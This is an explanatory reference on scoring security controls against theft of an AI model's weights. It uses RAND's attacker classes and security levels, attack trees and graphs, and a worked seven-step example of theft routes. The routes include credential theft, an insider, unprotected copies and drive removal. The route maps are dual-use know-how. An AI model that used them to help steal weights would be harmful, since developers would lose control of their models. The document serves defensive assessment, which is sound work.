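# Weighting security controls by where they sit on the routes to stealing an AI model's weights

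## Model weights, security levels and why equal scoring misleads

Model weights are the numerical parameters that training adjusts until an AI model performs well. They account for most of the difference between a capable model and a useless one with the same design. For the largest models, the weights file takes up terabytes. Anyone with a copy can run the model without the developer's knowledge, so the theft of weights has become a security problem of its own. It is usually called exfiltration, meaning the unauthorized copying of weights out of the developer's custody.

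A control is a technical, physical or organizational measure meant to stop, slow or detect an attack. Examples include a login that requires a hardware key, a guard at the data center door and a program that watches for employees who might sell secrets. An assessor will usually find that a developer has some controls in place, some missing and some half built, and must decide how much each gap matters. One way is to give each control a control weight, a number that sets how much it counts in the overall score, based on its position on the routes a thief could take. A gap that makes many routes easier, or leaves a route with no other controls, would then lower the developer's score more than a gap on one well-defended route. The simplest alternative is to count every control the same.

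### Why a theft is final

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report from RAND, an American nonprofit research organization, explains why a model's weights deserve more protection than a developer's other secrets. Training a leading model takes data, algorithms and a great deal of computing. Reported training costs were $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief who steals the weights skips the training and needs only the model's architecture and the computing power to run it. RAND put the cost of that computing power at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). The architecture is harder to keep secret than the weights, and a thief might infer it from the structure of the weights file.

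The developer also can't undo the theft. Copying leaves the original in place, so the developer may not notice it, and once a copy is on someone else's machine, the developer can neither delete it nor restrict its use. RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly, citing press reports on a Meta language model in March 2023 and a Mistral model in January 2024. A good average score is therefore worth little, because a developer that stops most attackers on most days but fails once permanently loses control of the weights.

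### How RAND sorted attackers, attacks and controls

RAND's researchers interviewed 32 experts, including government security staff, senior people at frontier AI companies and specialists in insider threats. They sorted attackers into five classes of operational capacity (OC1 to OC5) according to the people, time, money and access behind a single operation. Each security level (SL1 to SL5) is the grade of protection that should stop the corresponding class of attacker.

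| Attacker class | Rough size of one operation | Level meant to thwart it |
|---|---|---|
| OC1, amateurs | One person with limited expertise, several days, up to $1,000 | SL1 |
| OC2, professional opportunists | One broadly capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | SL2 |
| OC3, crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an employee with significant access | SL3 |
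| OC4, standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million, with state resources | SL4 |
| OC5, top-priority state operations | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, several years, up to $1 billion | SL5 |

RAND's OC3 category combines hackers and disgruntled employees because defending against either takes about the same investment, although the controls overlap only in part. RAND also makes weaker claims for the higher security levels. It says a system at SL1 "can likely" thwart its attackers, while one at SL5 "could plausibly be claimed" to thwart most of them. In 2024, RAND thought SL5 was out of reach.

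An attack vector is a kind of action that brings an attacker closer to the model weights, and RAND listed 38 of them in nine categories. RAND included a vector if its researchers found evidence of real-world use, if most of the experts who commented on it thought it nascent but likely, or if several experts vouched for cases that had never become public. Besides hacking, the list includes bribery, planting job candidates, tampering with suppliers and, at the extreme, military takeover.

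The experts estimated the feasibility of each attack vector for each attacker class on a scale of 1 to 5. Each score is the estimated chance that a single operation succeeds against an average technology company with SL1 protection, or against a specific defense if the attack targets one. A 1 means a chance of up to 20 percent, each further point raises the range by 20 percentage points, and a 5 means more than 80 percent. An operation succeeds if it brings the attacker closer to the model weights, even if it would not obtain them on its own. The scores are rough, since most experts commented on a minority of vectors and some gave ranges or remarks instead of numbers. RAND described the result as a conceptual "center of mass" of opinion, not a mathematical average.

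These scores determine each control's level. A control that counters a particular vector goes into the lowest level whose attacker class scores above 1 for that vector. The table below lists one vector from each of the nine categories with RAND's scores, and the last column shows the resulting level.

| Category | Example of a vector | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 | Level by the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
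| Running unauthorized code | Finding and exploiting a flaw unknown to the vendor | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 | SL2 |
| Compromising existing credentials | Social engineering (tricking staff) | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 | SL1 |
| Undermining the access control system | Code vulnerabilities in that system | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | SL3 |
| Bypassing the primary security system | Additional, less secure copies of the data | 2 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 5 | SL1 |
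| AI-specific attacks | Model extraction (reconstruction through queries) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | SL4 |
| Nontrivial access to data or networks | Side-channel attacks, such as reading leaked emissions | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | SL4 |
| Unauthorized physical access | Military takeover | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | SL5 |
| Supply chain | Outside code built into the developer's own | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 | SL2 |
| Human intelligence | Bribes and cooperation | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 | SL3 |

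This sorting produces a benchmark for each level, which lists the minimum controls a system at that level should have. The lists are cumulative, so SL3 includes everything in SL1 and SL2. They broadly follow the rule. For example, an insider threat program first appears at SL3, where bribery becomes feasible. Protection against the simplest emission-reading attacks first appears at SL4, with more elaborate countermeasures at SL5.

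But RAND used the rule only as a starting point. It also consulted experts in repeated rounds to account for interactions between controls and the need for several layers in case one fails, which it distinguished from "a strict formulaic process." Outsiders therefore could not recompute the lists from the feasibility scores alone.

### What the levels leave open

The placement rule determines when a control becomes necessary, but not how much it matters after that, because the rule depends only on whether a score exceeds 1. For OC3 attackers, bribery scores 4 (likely to succeed) and code vulnerabilities in the access control system score 2 (unlikely to succeed), yet controls against both belong at SL3. The level number doesn't measure a control's weight either. A control at SL4 counters something that weaker attackers cannot do, but it doesn't necessarily protect more than a control at SL1.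 If anything, the basic controls face more attackers.

An assessor can use the security level to decide when a gap can be ignored. In the published scores, nine attack vectors, including armed break-in, stay at 1 for every attacker class up to OC3 and rise only for state operations (RAND's own text counts eight). A developer aiming for SL3 loses nothing by not defending against them. A control's weight therefore has to be set relative to a named class of attacker.

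Within a security level, the list presents every control the same way. The SL3 benchmark, for example, gives one line to keeping a risk register and one line to letting authorized users access the model weights only through a software interface that makes illegitimate copying harder. RAND hints at priorities in its commentary. At SL3, it calls the interface restriction critical, along with reducing the number of people who have access. At SL2, it stresses gathering all copies of the model weights onto a few monitored systems, because many other protections depend on that. But RAND does not quantify these priorities.

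RAND found that its experts agreed more on which measures belong in each benchmark than on which of those measures matter most, and their opinions diverged further at the higher security levels. This is discouraging for anyone hoping to set control weights by asking experts.

Two years later, in RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) extended the framework from model weights to the techniques behind them, but stated outright that they do not prioritize measures within a level. They think organizations should set those priorities according to their own circumstances. That is reasonable advice for a security team, which knows its own systems, but it is less helpful to an outside assessor who must compare two developers or explain to a third party why one gap was tolerable and another was not.

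RAND says its lists of benchmarks are neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime. A summary under the same title from Irregular, the security company whose chief executive co-wrote the report, describes them as preliminary systems that "roughly" achieve each level. But the levels are now used as yardsticks. *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a first-revision standard for AI data centers from 2026, takes its name and its target attacker from RAND's top level. When a level serves as a requirement, someone has to judge how far short of it a developer falls.

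### What goes wrong with a plain count

The obvious way to score a developer against a list of security controls is to count how many it meets. A developer that meets six of seven controls scores six sevenths, or about 86 percent. Counting is quick, anyone can check it, and two assessors who agree on the facts will agree on the score. They also don't have to argue about how important each control is, which RAND's experts could not settle.

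Suppose there are five routes to stealing the model weights, where each route is a set of steps that together are enough to steal them, but not if any step is left out. Two developers each meet six of the same seven controls, so a plain count scores them equally. But the control the first developer lacks acts on only one route, while the one the second lacks acts on four. A thief would therefore face every obstacle the list calls for on four routes at the first developer, but on only one at the second.

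If the second developer's four routes each have another strong control, and the first developer's single route has none, the first developer is more exposed. An assessor therefore needs to know both how many routes a control acts on and what other controls protect each route, but a list of controls includes neither fact.

Equal scoring also gives controls different weights, depending on how the list happens to be divided into items. For example, RAND's SL3 benchmark has an entry for advanced red-teaming, in which a hired team attacks the developer's systems to find weaknesses. The entry has six sub-items, including an elite external team, substantial funding, and access to design and code. A developer with no red-teaming loses one point if the entry is scored as a single item, but six if each sub-item is scored separately.

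RAND's account of how attacks work raises a deeper objection to adding up points. Conceptually distinct attack vectors can often act as independent paths to the model weights. Even if a developer has comprehensive security everywhere else, a thief can take a less secure copy of the file. RAND concluded that extra investment against one category of attack, such as running unauthorized code, does not compensate for gaps against another, such as physical access or human intelligence. But when points are added up, a point earned in one place cancels a point lost in another. Weighted sums have the same problem. Better control weights increase the penalty for important gaps, but as long as the final score is a sum, a developer can still offset an open route with good marks elsewhere.

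Replacing grades with a pass/fail test that requires every item does not solve the problem, because a developer missing one minor item would fail SL3 just as one missing thirty would. RAND acknowledged that an organization's best setup may differ from the benchmark, and suggested using the lists to see whether security "consistently falls short" of what experts expect or reaches similar goals in a slightly different way. To tell the difference, the assessor still has to judge which shortfalls matter.

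### Two questions for any replacement

A scheme that weights controls by their place on the routes has to pass two tests before it deserves more trust than a count.

Plain counting lets different assessors derive the same control weights with almost no effort. Weighting by routes loses this consistency, at least at first, because someone has to draw the routes and decide which controls act on them, and two careful people may draw them differently. If the result depends on the assessor, a developer can fairly object that its score reflects the assessor and not its security. The "heavy lifting" finding illustrates this concern. A route-based method is an improvement only if it replaces a broad question on which experts differ (how important is this control?) with narrower ones on which they mostly agree (can an attacker get from one point to another without passing this control?).

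The control weights may not hold against an attacker who chains several partial gaps, meaning controls that exist but are incomplete in coverage, strength or speed. RAND scored the feasibility of each vector separately and said that this leaves out an attacker's ability to combine vectors creatively. That ability affected the security levels only indirectly, through the experts' recommendations. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that a vector is a single technique, not a complete operation, and that a real campaign will typically chain several from different categories. The breach of the password manager LastPass, one of RAND's examples, began with a flaw in media software on an employee's personal computer. A fix for that flaw had existed for more than two years.

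A scorecard could easily treat a gap like that as minor. A developer might update software promptly on company machines but not on the home computers staff sometimes use, require hardware keys for most accounts but not all, and monitor copies of the model weights everywhere except on one old research server. Each control is nearly complete, so an assessor who looks at them separately might deduct a few points for each. But if an attacker can use the home computer to reach an account without a hardware key, and that account can read the research server, the three gaps together form a complete route to the weights.

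## Mapping the routes to the weights and the controls on them

To find a route like that before a thief does, an assessor has to record how the steps connect, which a list of controls leaves out. The work has five parts, in this order:

1. Name the model and find every environment that holds a copy of its weights.
2. Choose the class of attacker.
3. List the steps that such an attacker could take.
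4. Join the steps into routes.
5. Attach each control to the steps it affects.

### Every copy, and a named attacker

RAND considered five environments in which a developer may have to protect a model: training, research on large trained models, internal deployment, public deployment through an interface that customers can query, and on-premises deployment, where another organization runs the model itself. Each environment can hold its own copy of the weights, on different machines and with different staff. An assessor who maps only the training cluster could miss the copy in a customer's building. The list of copies should also include backups and drives in transit. If a copy is missed, the map will omit every route to it but still look complete.

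The assessor also has to decide what counts as theft. RAND's scope includes mimicry, in which an attacker uses a model's answers to build an imitation without touching the weights file. Counting mimicry adds routes through the public interface. Schneier's *Attack Trees* (1999) recommended a separate diagram for each attacker goal, so theft and sabotage would get separate maps even if they share some steps.

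Schneier also argued that the attacker's characteristics determine which parts of a diagram matter. Bored graduate students usually won't try bribery or blackmail, while organized criminals will pay for expensive attacks and risk jail. For model weights, an assessor can pick one of RAND's operational capacity classes and leave out the steps beyond its reach. RAND defined each class to have all the capacities of the classes below it, so the map for a weaker class is the map for a stronger one with some steps removed.

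### Attack trees

An attack tree puts the attacker's goal at the top and breaks it into smaller goals until it reaches individual actions. In Schneier's example, a thief who wants to open a safe can pick the lock, learn the combination, cut the safe open or arrange for a faulty installation. Any one of these is enough, so they are OR branches. Learning the combination by eavesdropping requires both listening in on the owner and getting the owner to say the numbers aloud, so those are AND branches.

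The analyst marks each action at the bottom of the tree as possible or impossible and works upward. An OR goal is possible if any of its branches is possible, and an AND goal is possible only if all of its branches are. Schneier's marks leave two possible attacks on the safe, cutting it open and bribing the owner.

Similarly, an OR goal costs as much as its cheapest branch, and an AND goal costs the sum of its branches. In Schneier's made-up figures, the cheapest attack without special equipment is a $20,000 bribe to someone who knows the combination. If the owner pays that person more, raising the bribe needed to $80,000, the cost of opening the safe rises only to $60,000, because the thief switches to threats. A control's benefit therefore depends partly on the thief's next-best route, which an assessor cannot learn by studying that control alone.

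People build these trees by hand. In Schneier's procedure, one person writes down every attack they can think of and breaks each into parts, then someone else adds what is missing. They repeat this, possibly for months. Schneier admitted that people can always forget an attack. The method's advantage is that the tree can include anything a person can describe, such as bribery.

Two people can draw the same attacks in different ways, so it helps to have an exact definition of what a tree means. Mauw and Oostdijk, in *Foundations of Attack Trees*, gave one. They treat a tree as a set of attacks, where each attack is a collection of bottom-level actions. Writing M(x) for the meaning of a node x, their definition comes to this:

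- For a bottom-level action x, M(x) contains one attack, which consists of x alone.
- For an OR node, M(x OR y) contains every attack in M(x) and every attack in M(y).
- For an AND node, M(x AND y) contains every combination of one attack from M(x) with one from M(y).

Their example of entering a building illegally has three attacks: steal a key and open the door, force the lock and open the door, or pick the lock and open the door. Two trees are equivalent if they produce the same set of attacks, and Mauw and Oostdijk proved that two rewriting rules are enough to turn any tree into any equivalent one. Two assessors can therefore ignore the layout of their drawings and compare their lists of attacks. (A route, as used here, is slightly stricter, because it leaves out any attack that contains a smaller one.)

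The definition ignores the order of the actions. This doesn't matter for judging whether a theft is possible, but it loses information about detection. An alarm at the first step gives defenders more time to respond than one at the last step, which may come after the weights have been copied out. An assessor who uses plain trees should note the order separately.

### Attack graphs

An attack graph shows all the paths through a system that end with the intruder reaching their goal. Drawing one by hand becomes unmanageable for a large network. *Two Formal Analyses of Attack Graphs* (Jha, Sheyner and Wing, 2002) describes red teams drawing "gigantic" attack graphs by hand. In *Automated Generation and Analysis of Attack Graphs*, Sheyner and colleagues (2002) considered this impractical beyond a hundred nodes and built a tool to generate the graphs instead.

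*Information Assurance Science and Engineering Project* (Longstaff and Wing, 2004) reprints the paper that describes the method. The user describes the network's machines, their services and known flaws, which machines can connect, and which accept logins from each other without a password. The user also writes a rule for each kind of attack, stating what must be true before it and what changes after it. A model checker, a program that tests whether a system can ever reach a forbidden state, then looks for ways to violate a security requirement such as "the intruder never controls the database server." An ordinary model checker stops after finding one way, but this one finds them all.

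The tool's attack graph is proven to be exhaustive, meaning that it contains every attack possible in the user's model of the system. The proof does not cover attacks outside that model, so if the user never wrote a rule for walking out with a drive, the graph will omit that attack.

Sheyner's graph was hard to use for large networks because each node describes the state of the whole network, and the number of possible states can grow exponentially with the network's size. Ou, Boyer and McQueen (2006), in *A Scalable Approach to Attack Graph Generation*, tried Sheyner's tool on ten machines with five flaws each. It took about 15 minutes and produced a graph with 10 million edges, partly because it listed the same independent actions in many different orders. They also cited Lippmann and Ingols (2005), *An Annotated Review of Past Papers on Attack Graphs*, which found that no system had analyzed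 a network of more than 20 machines.

Ou and colleagues built their own generator on MulVAL, a program that reasons from facts and rules. Scanners supply facts about machines and networks, and the rules describe how attacks work. Under one rule, an attacker can run code on a machine if they can reach a program there that accepts network connections and has a flaw allowing remote takeover. MulVAL keeps applying the rules until they produce no new facts. Each node in the resulting graph is a single fact, such as the attacker's ability to change files on a server, instead of the state of the whole network. This kept the graph small enough for Ou and colleagues to generate one for 1,000 fully connected machines on an ordinary computer of the time.

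| | Attack tree | Sheyner's attack graph | MulVAL's attack graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | What people know about the system and its attackers | A model of the network, plus attack rules | Scanner findings and network settings, plus attack rules |
| Meaning of a node | A goal or an action | The state of the whole network | One fact about the network or the attacker |
| Construction | By hand, with review by others | Automatic once someone has written the model and rules | Automatic once the data and rules are in place |
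| Main weakness | People forget attacks | The graph can grow exponentially | Attacks must have causes that the input can express |

### What a network scanner cannot find

A scanner records the services, software versions and known flaws on the machines it can reach. An employee who sells a copy of the model weights may use a correctly configured account on a fully updated machine, so there is nothing for the scanner to find. The scanner also has nothing to find when someone pulls a drive from a rack, or when a spy uses a side-channel attack to work out secrets from a machine's electromagnetic emissions or power use.

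Ou and colleagues argued that computer attacks almost always stem from misconfigurations. That assumption is reasonable for the break-ins they modeled but poor for model weights, because a recruited insider may have exactly the access the developer intended. Older graph methods, such as the one in Phillips and Swiler's *A Graph-Based System for Network-Vulnerability Analysis*, could already represent an attacker who starts inside the network, but starting there is different from being a trusted employee with permission to read the weights file. An assessor could write a rule under which recruiting an employee with read access gives the attacker read access, but the rule would need to know which employees would take a bribe, and no scanner can detect that.

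Scanners don't cover most of the attack vectors in four of RAND's categories: nontrivial access to data or networks, physical access, supply chains and human intelligence. These categories contain 18 of RAND's 38 vectors, and RAND's experts gave widely varying answers about them. Their answers varied relatively little on the 15 vectors in the four conventional digital categories. Software therefore automates the mapping of routes on which experts already mostly agree, and assessors have to map the rest by hand.

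An assessor can still combine the two methods in one map. Ou and colleagues describe their graph as a special case of Schneier's tree, and Schneier designed trees so that one could become a branch of another. The assessor can generate the network part, reduce it to the few steps that matter, and attach it to a hand-drawn tree covering people, buildings and suppliers.

### RAND's vectors as a checklist

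Checking the map against RAND's list of 38 attack vectors can help the assessor notice missing attacks. For each vector, the assessor records which step on the map it matches, that the chosen class of attacker cannot use it, or that the developer has nothing it could target. A vector without an answer is a gap in the map. RAND called the list illustrative and expected security experts to be unaware of some attacks, so answering for every vector shows only that the assessor has considered the attacks on the list.

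RAND's list of 38 vectors does not show how they connect, so it is not yet a map. For example, the list includes both stealing a password and finding an unprotected copy of the weights, but whether the password opens the server with the copy depends on the developer's network, which the list could not include. The list also has no entry for simply sending a large file out over an ordinary network connection, although many thefts would end that way.

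RAND's feasibility scores can't be multiplied along a route to fill in the connections, because each score already factors in the attacker's ability to carry out other attacks that must come first. Multiplying them would count some obstacles twice. The scores also assume an average company, not the developer under assessment. Each score is based on the most capable actor in its class for that vector. In OC3, the best briber and the best hacker may be different groups, so a route that needs both could be harder than either score indicates.

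### An invented example with seven steps

The rest of this reference uses the invented developer below to compare methods. The attacker belongs to OC3, the class that includes crime syndicates and insiders, and theft means obtaining a complete copy of the weights file.

| Step | What happens | Closest category in RAND's list |
|---|---|---|
| A | The attacker steals a staff credential | Compromising existing credentials |
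| B | The attacker exploits unpatched software | Running unauthorized code |
| C | The attacker enters the main weight store | Undermining the access control system, or expanding stolen access |
| D | The attacker sends the model weights out over the network | None |
| E | The attacker recruits an insider who can already read the model weights | Human intelligence |
| F | The attacker finds an unprotected extra copy | Bypassing the primary security system |
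| G | The attacker removes a drive from the data center | Unauthorized physical access |

There are five routes:

- **A-C-D:** steal a credential, enter the main store and send the file out.
- **B-C-D:** exploit unpatched software, enter the main store and send the file out.
- **A-F-D:** steal a credential, use it to reach the extra copy and send the file out.
- **E-D:** recruit an insider, who sends the file out.
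- **G:** remove a drive that holds the model weights.

Each route depends on facts about this developer. Route B-F-D does not exist because the machine with unpatched software cannot connect to the server with the extra copy. The insider in E-D does not need step C because reading the model weights is part of the job. Step G is enough on its own because the thief can read the drive's contents. If the developer encrypted the drives and kept the keys elsewhere, the thief would also need a key, and the route would have at least two steps. An insider removing a drive does not count as a separate route, E-G, because G already works without E.

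As a tree, the example is G OR (D AND (E OR (C AND (A OR B)) OR (A AND F))). Another assessor might group the two uses of the stolen credential and write G OR (D AND (E OR (A AND (C OR F)) OR (B AND C))). Under Mauw and Oostdijk's definition, both trees represent the same five routes.

The checklist also shows that the example is too small, because it has no AI-specific attacks, side channels or supply chain attacks. RAND scored model extraction and side-channel attacks at 1 for OC3, so an assessor could justify leaving those two out. But RAND gave a 4 for OC3 to outside code built into the developer's own software, so a real map would need a step for it.

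Four of the five routes share step D, so a calculation that treats the routes as unrelated will be wrong. Mauw and Oostdijk give the cost of defense as an example of a quantity that an analyst cannot safely calculate from the bottom of a tree upward. Suppose there are only the two routes through the main store, and blocking any one step costs one unit. Working up the tree gives a cost of one, since blocking C stops both routes. Adding the cheapest block for A-C-D to the cheapest block for B-C-D gives two, because the sum counts the same block twice. The map has to record which steps the routes share, and any formula for control weights has to use that information.

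### Attaching the controls

Each step in the example has one control. RAND's benchmarks contain some version of all seven.

| Step | Control | Main effect | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Hardware security keys for staff logins | Prevents | Every account requiring a key |
| B | Frequent software updates | Prevents | A complete list of machines |
| C | Approval by a second person | Prevents | An access system that enforces the approval |
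| D | Cap on outgoing data | Slows | A weights file much larger than normal output |
| E | Insider threat program | Detects | Staff who follow up on warnings |
| F | Monitoring for copies across the network | Detects | A complete search, and staff who follow up |
| G | Guards and device checks | Prevents | Guards on duty at all hours |

The columns correspond to three questions that an assessor should answer before giving a control any credit.

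**Does it prevent, slow or detect the step?** A control that prevents a step makes the attempt fail. One that slows the step only delays the attacker, which helps only if someone notices and acts in that time. One that detects the step helps only if staff respond before the copy leaves, because the developer cannot recover it afterward. Assessors often record all three as "in place," even though an alarm that staff read two days after a transfer has finished does little to protect the weights.

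**Which steps does it touch?** An assessor should attach a control only to steps where there is evidence that it applies, such as a configuration file or a test, because a control's name is a poor guide to its reach. In the small network that Sheyner and colleagues used to test their tool, an intrusion detection system monitored traffic between the outside world and two servers but not traffic between the servers. It also could not detect some variants of certain attacks. Crediting "intrusion detection" to the whole network would have counted unmonitored steps as covered. One control may touch several steps, and in a fuller map hardware keys might protect step C as well as step A.

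Two controls that rely on the same login system can fail together, so they should not count as independent backups. RAND's benchmarks specify two independent security layers at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* similarly requires encrypted links between facilities to use at least two encryption devices in series from different suppliers, so that a flaw in one supplier's device does not expose the traffic.

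### A cap on outgoing data

The control on step D comes from the same standard. The SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit group that works with AI developers, data center operators and government specialists, published draft 0.1 of it in March 2026. The draft adds requirements to NIST SP 800-53, the US government's general catalogue of security controls, and covers only measures that developers must plan years ahead, such as those involving buildings and hardware.

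The standard places every system with direct access to the most sensitive models inside a "Weight Enclave," an isolated part of a network that itself has no outside connections. Hardware limits how fast data can leave the enclave, regardless of who sends it or why, so the limit slows a theft even if nobody detects it. The shortest possible theft time is the size of the weights file divided by the permitted rate. With invented numbers, a 2-terabyte file would take about four and a half hours over an unrestricted connection of one gigabit per second. A cap of one megabyte per second would increase that to about 23 days, and a cap one-tenth as high would increase it to more than seven months.

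This control is unusually well placed on the map, because a thief who steals a credential, exploits old software or recruits an insider still has to send the file out. But its position depends on several conditions that a tick on a checklist would not show.

The standard assumes that the model is much larger than the outputs that legitimately leave the enclave, and calls for other controls where that isn't true. A developer with a lot of outgoing traffic would need a higher cap, which protects less. The standard suggests reducing that traffic, for example by removing a model's intermediate reasoning before its answers leave. It gives no number for the cap and lists the right threshold as an open question. Each enclave has its own cap, so a thief with access to three enclaves holding the same model could take a third of the file from each and finish in a third of the time, unless the developer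 monitors the enclaves together.

Under the standard as written, the cap doesn't cover a copy outside the enclave. In the example, it would cover routes A-C-D, B-C-D and E-D but not A-F-D, because the forgotten copy never crosses the enclave's boundary. The example therefore assumes a broader cap that covers every machine that could hold a copy. If a developer has only the narrower cap, the assessor should split step D into sending from the enclave and sending from elsewhere, although splitting steps can change the control weights.

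The cap also makes step G more important, because it allows transfers above the limit only on encrypted physical media. A developer that moves models between sites will therefore have more drives in transit, so encrypting and guarding them matters more.

A control's position on the map also doesn't show how well it works. RAND's experts had a heated debate about limiting the output rate of systems with access to the model weights. Some considered it an extremely useful way to prevent theft with little effect on legitimate work, while others thought it ineffective and impossible to do without serious harm to that work. A map can show that four routes pass through step D, but the assessor needs separate evidence of whether the output limit there works, such as a test in which someone tries to send out a large file.

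### Controls that sit on no single route

Some of the most valuable security work does not block any step on a route. RAND found "overwhelming agreement" among its experts on two points, one of which was the importance of modern, well-implemented foundations and infrastructure. These let a security team control and monitor its systems, apply other measures more effectively and respond to incidents. RAND's benchmarks for SL1 through SL4 also cover the security team's capacity, which rises from basic incident response at SL1 to the ability to discover unknown software flaws at SL4. An assessor who weighted controls only by the routes they block would give a skilled security team a weight of zero.

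Some of these enabling controls turn out to have a place on the map. For example, gathering all copies of the model weights onto a few systems supports other controls, but it also removes step F and the route that uses it. The assessor should record that effect on the map, as with any other control. Whatever can't be placed on the map can be treated in three ways.

An enabling control can be a *precondition*, meaning that another control gets credit only if the enabling control is in place. Suppose the developer in the example has nobody who follows up on security warnings. The insider threat program at E and the monitoring at F then get no credit, because both only detect attacks. Route A-F-D still has the hardware keys and the cap, but E-D has only the cap. This finding is specific, and the developer can check the reasoning. The drawback is that a team that is present but slow has to count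 as either adequate or absent.

A *multiplier* avoids this by scaling the scores of controls that depend on the team. If the monitoring at F would score 0.8 out of 1 with an excellent team, and the assessor gives the actual team a factor of 0.5, the monitoring scores 0.4. But the 0.5 is hard to justify. RAND's experts agreed that foundations matter, but RAND did not estimate how much they strengthen other controls. Multiplying several factors also lowers scores quickly. Four enabling controls at 0.8 each would reduce an otherwise perfect control's score to 0.41. And if the assessor has already marked down the monitoring because staff respond slowly, the multiplier would penalize the same weakness twice.

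The last option is to give enabling controls a *separate score*, reported next to the results for the routes. This needs no invented factors and keeps the map simple. It also lets the assessor include things that affect everything a little, such as whether managers support the security team when it slows down other work. But a reader may look only at the main result, and the separate score does not show which routes a weak team leaves open.

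Preconditions seem best where an assessor can name the control that would stop working and explain why. A separate score suits the rest, provided nobody averages it with the route results, because good management could then offset an open route. Multipliers are more useful as a check. If varying them within a plausible range changes which gaps look most serious, the ranking depends on a number nobody has measured.

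## Calculating a control's weight from the map

The next step is to turn each control's position on the map into a numerical weight. Reliability engineers do something similar for power plants and aircraft, which fail when certain combinations of parts fail. They call such a combination a minimal cut set if it includes no unnecessary parts. A route to the model weights is also a minimal cut set, with a successful theft as the failure and each step the attacker gets past as a failed part. Many of the engineers' formulas, known as importance measures, therefore apply here too.

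Each step in the invented example has one control, so the number calculated for a step is also the weight of its control. To keep the arithmetic simple, "closing" a step means its control makes the step impossible, although few real controls work that well. A control that applies to several steps would close all of them at once.

### Counting routes

The simplest rule gives each control one point for every route it acts on. In the example, the cap on outgoing data (D) gets 4 of a possible 5 points. The hardware keys (A) and the second-person approval (C) get 2 each, and the controls on B, E, F and G get 1 each.

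An assessor needs only the map to do this count, and anyone can check it. But every route counts the same, whether it takes an afternoon or a year, and so does every step on it. The guards at G and the software updates at B get one point each, although the guards are the only obstacle on their route, while a thief who gets past B still has to get through C and D. A control with no backup earns more if each route is worth one point and its steps share that point equally. D then gets 1.5, G gets 1, A and C get 0.67 each, E gets 0.5, and B and F get 0.33 each.

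Under either version, a control's weight depends on how finely the assessor draws the map. Suppose the assessor splits A into tricking an employee out of a password and buying a leaked one. The five routes become seven, and F is on two routes instead of one. The monitoring at F now gets twice as many points under the simple count, even though nothing at the developer has changed.

### Path scores from network security

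Network security researchers have proposed scores for a whole attack graph. An assessor can use any of them to weight a control by removing the step that the control blocks and measuring how much the score changes. Idika and Bhargava's *Extending Attack Graph-Based Security Metrics and Aggregating Their Application* examines three scores: the length of the shortest path, the number of paths and the mean path length, where length is the number of flaws the attacker has to exploit. It finds that each score can mislead.

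One comparison uses two small networks. In the first, an attacker has seven ways to reach the goal with a single exploit. In the second, only one way takes a single exploit and the rest take more. The shortest path is one exploit in both, so they rank as equally secure by that measure. Counting paths ignores effort, even though a network with one easy path may be less secure than a network with 20 very hard ones. Mean path length can stay the same when defenders remove flaws. If the defenders of the first network remove six of its seven flaws, the mean is still one.

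In the theft example, the routes have lengths of 3, 3, 3, 2 and 1, so the mean is 2.4. Closing C removes two of the three-step routes, which lowers the mean to 2 and makes theft look easier even though the thief has fewer routes.

Idika and Bhargava correct this by dividing the mean by the number of paths. Closing C then raises the score from 0.48 to 0.67, as it should. But closing a route can also lower the corrected score. A developer with one route of one step and another of ten steps would score 2.75, and closing the longer route would lower the score to 1. Idika and Bhargava don't rely on this score alone. They compare two networks on the shortest path, the number of paths and the corrected mean, and the security engineer either ranks the three by priority or goes with the majority. Enoch, Hong and colleagues (2020), in *Composite Metrics for Network Security Analysis*, likewise concluded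 that no existing score represents a network's overall security.

### The chance of theft

A count doesn't distinguish steps that nearly always succeed from steps that nearly always fail, so an assessor who can estimate the chance of success at each step can do better. In the example, suppose the attacker's chances of success, once any earlier steps on the route are complete, are 0.5 at A, 0.2 at B, 0.4 at C, 0.5 at D, 0.1 at E, 0.5 at F and 0.05 at G. Suppose also that the steps are independent, so that success at one doesn't make success at another more likely, although real steps are often correlated.

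Wang, Islam and colleagues, in *An Attack Graph-Based Probabilistic Security Metric*, give two rules for combining such chances:

- If an attack needs two things at once, multiply their chances, then multiply by the attack's own chance.
- If either of two attacks is enough, add their chances and subtract the product, so that cases where both succeed don't count twice.

These rules need care when routes share steps. Applied mechanically up the first tree drawn for the example, they give a 28.1 percent chance of theft. That is too high, because the stolen credential at A appears in two branches and the rules treat it as two separate thefts. Treating all five routes as unrelated is worse and gives 31.8 percent. The correct calculation splits the problem according to whether A succeeds:

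1. If A succeeds, the attacker needs C or F to reach a copy, which has a chance of 1 − 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.7. Adding the insider at E raises this to 1 − 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.73.
2. If A fails, the attacker needs both B and C, which has a chance of 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08. Adding the insider raises this to 1 − 0.92 × 0.9 = 0.172.
3. Since A succeeds half the time, the attacker can read a copy with a chance of 0.5 × 0.73 + 0.5 × 0.172 = 0.451.
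4. Sending the file out works half the time, which leaves 0.2255.
5. Adding the drive at G gives 1 − 0.7745 × 0.95 = 0.264.

The chance of theft is therefore 26.4 percent if the attacker tries every route. An attacker who commits to a single route has at most a 12.5 percent chance, by taking A-F-D.

Wang and colleagues also suggest reading each step's probability as the fraction of attackers who can and will carry it out, given the chance to try. This makes the number easier to interpret, but it mixes skill with willingness, so better guards could have the same effect on G as criminals losing interest in the step.

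Graphs generated by software can also contain loops, since an attacker may be able to move from one machine to a second and back again. Wang and colleagues count only the first arrival at each point. To score a step, they cut every link leading out of it, delete whatever the attacker can no longer reach, and use the remaining graph to calculate the chance that the attacker reaches the step.

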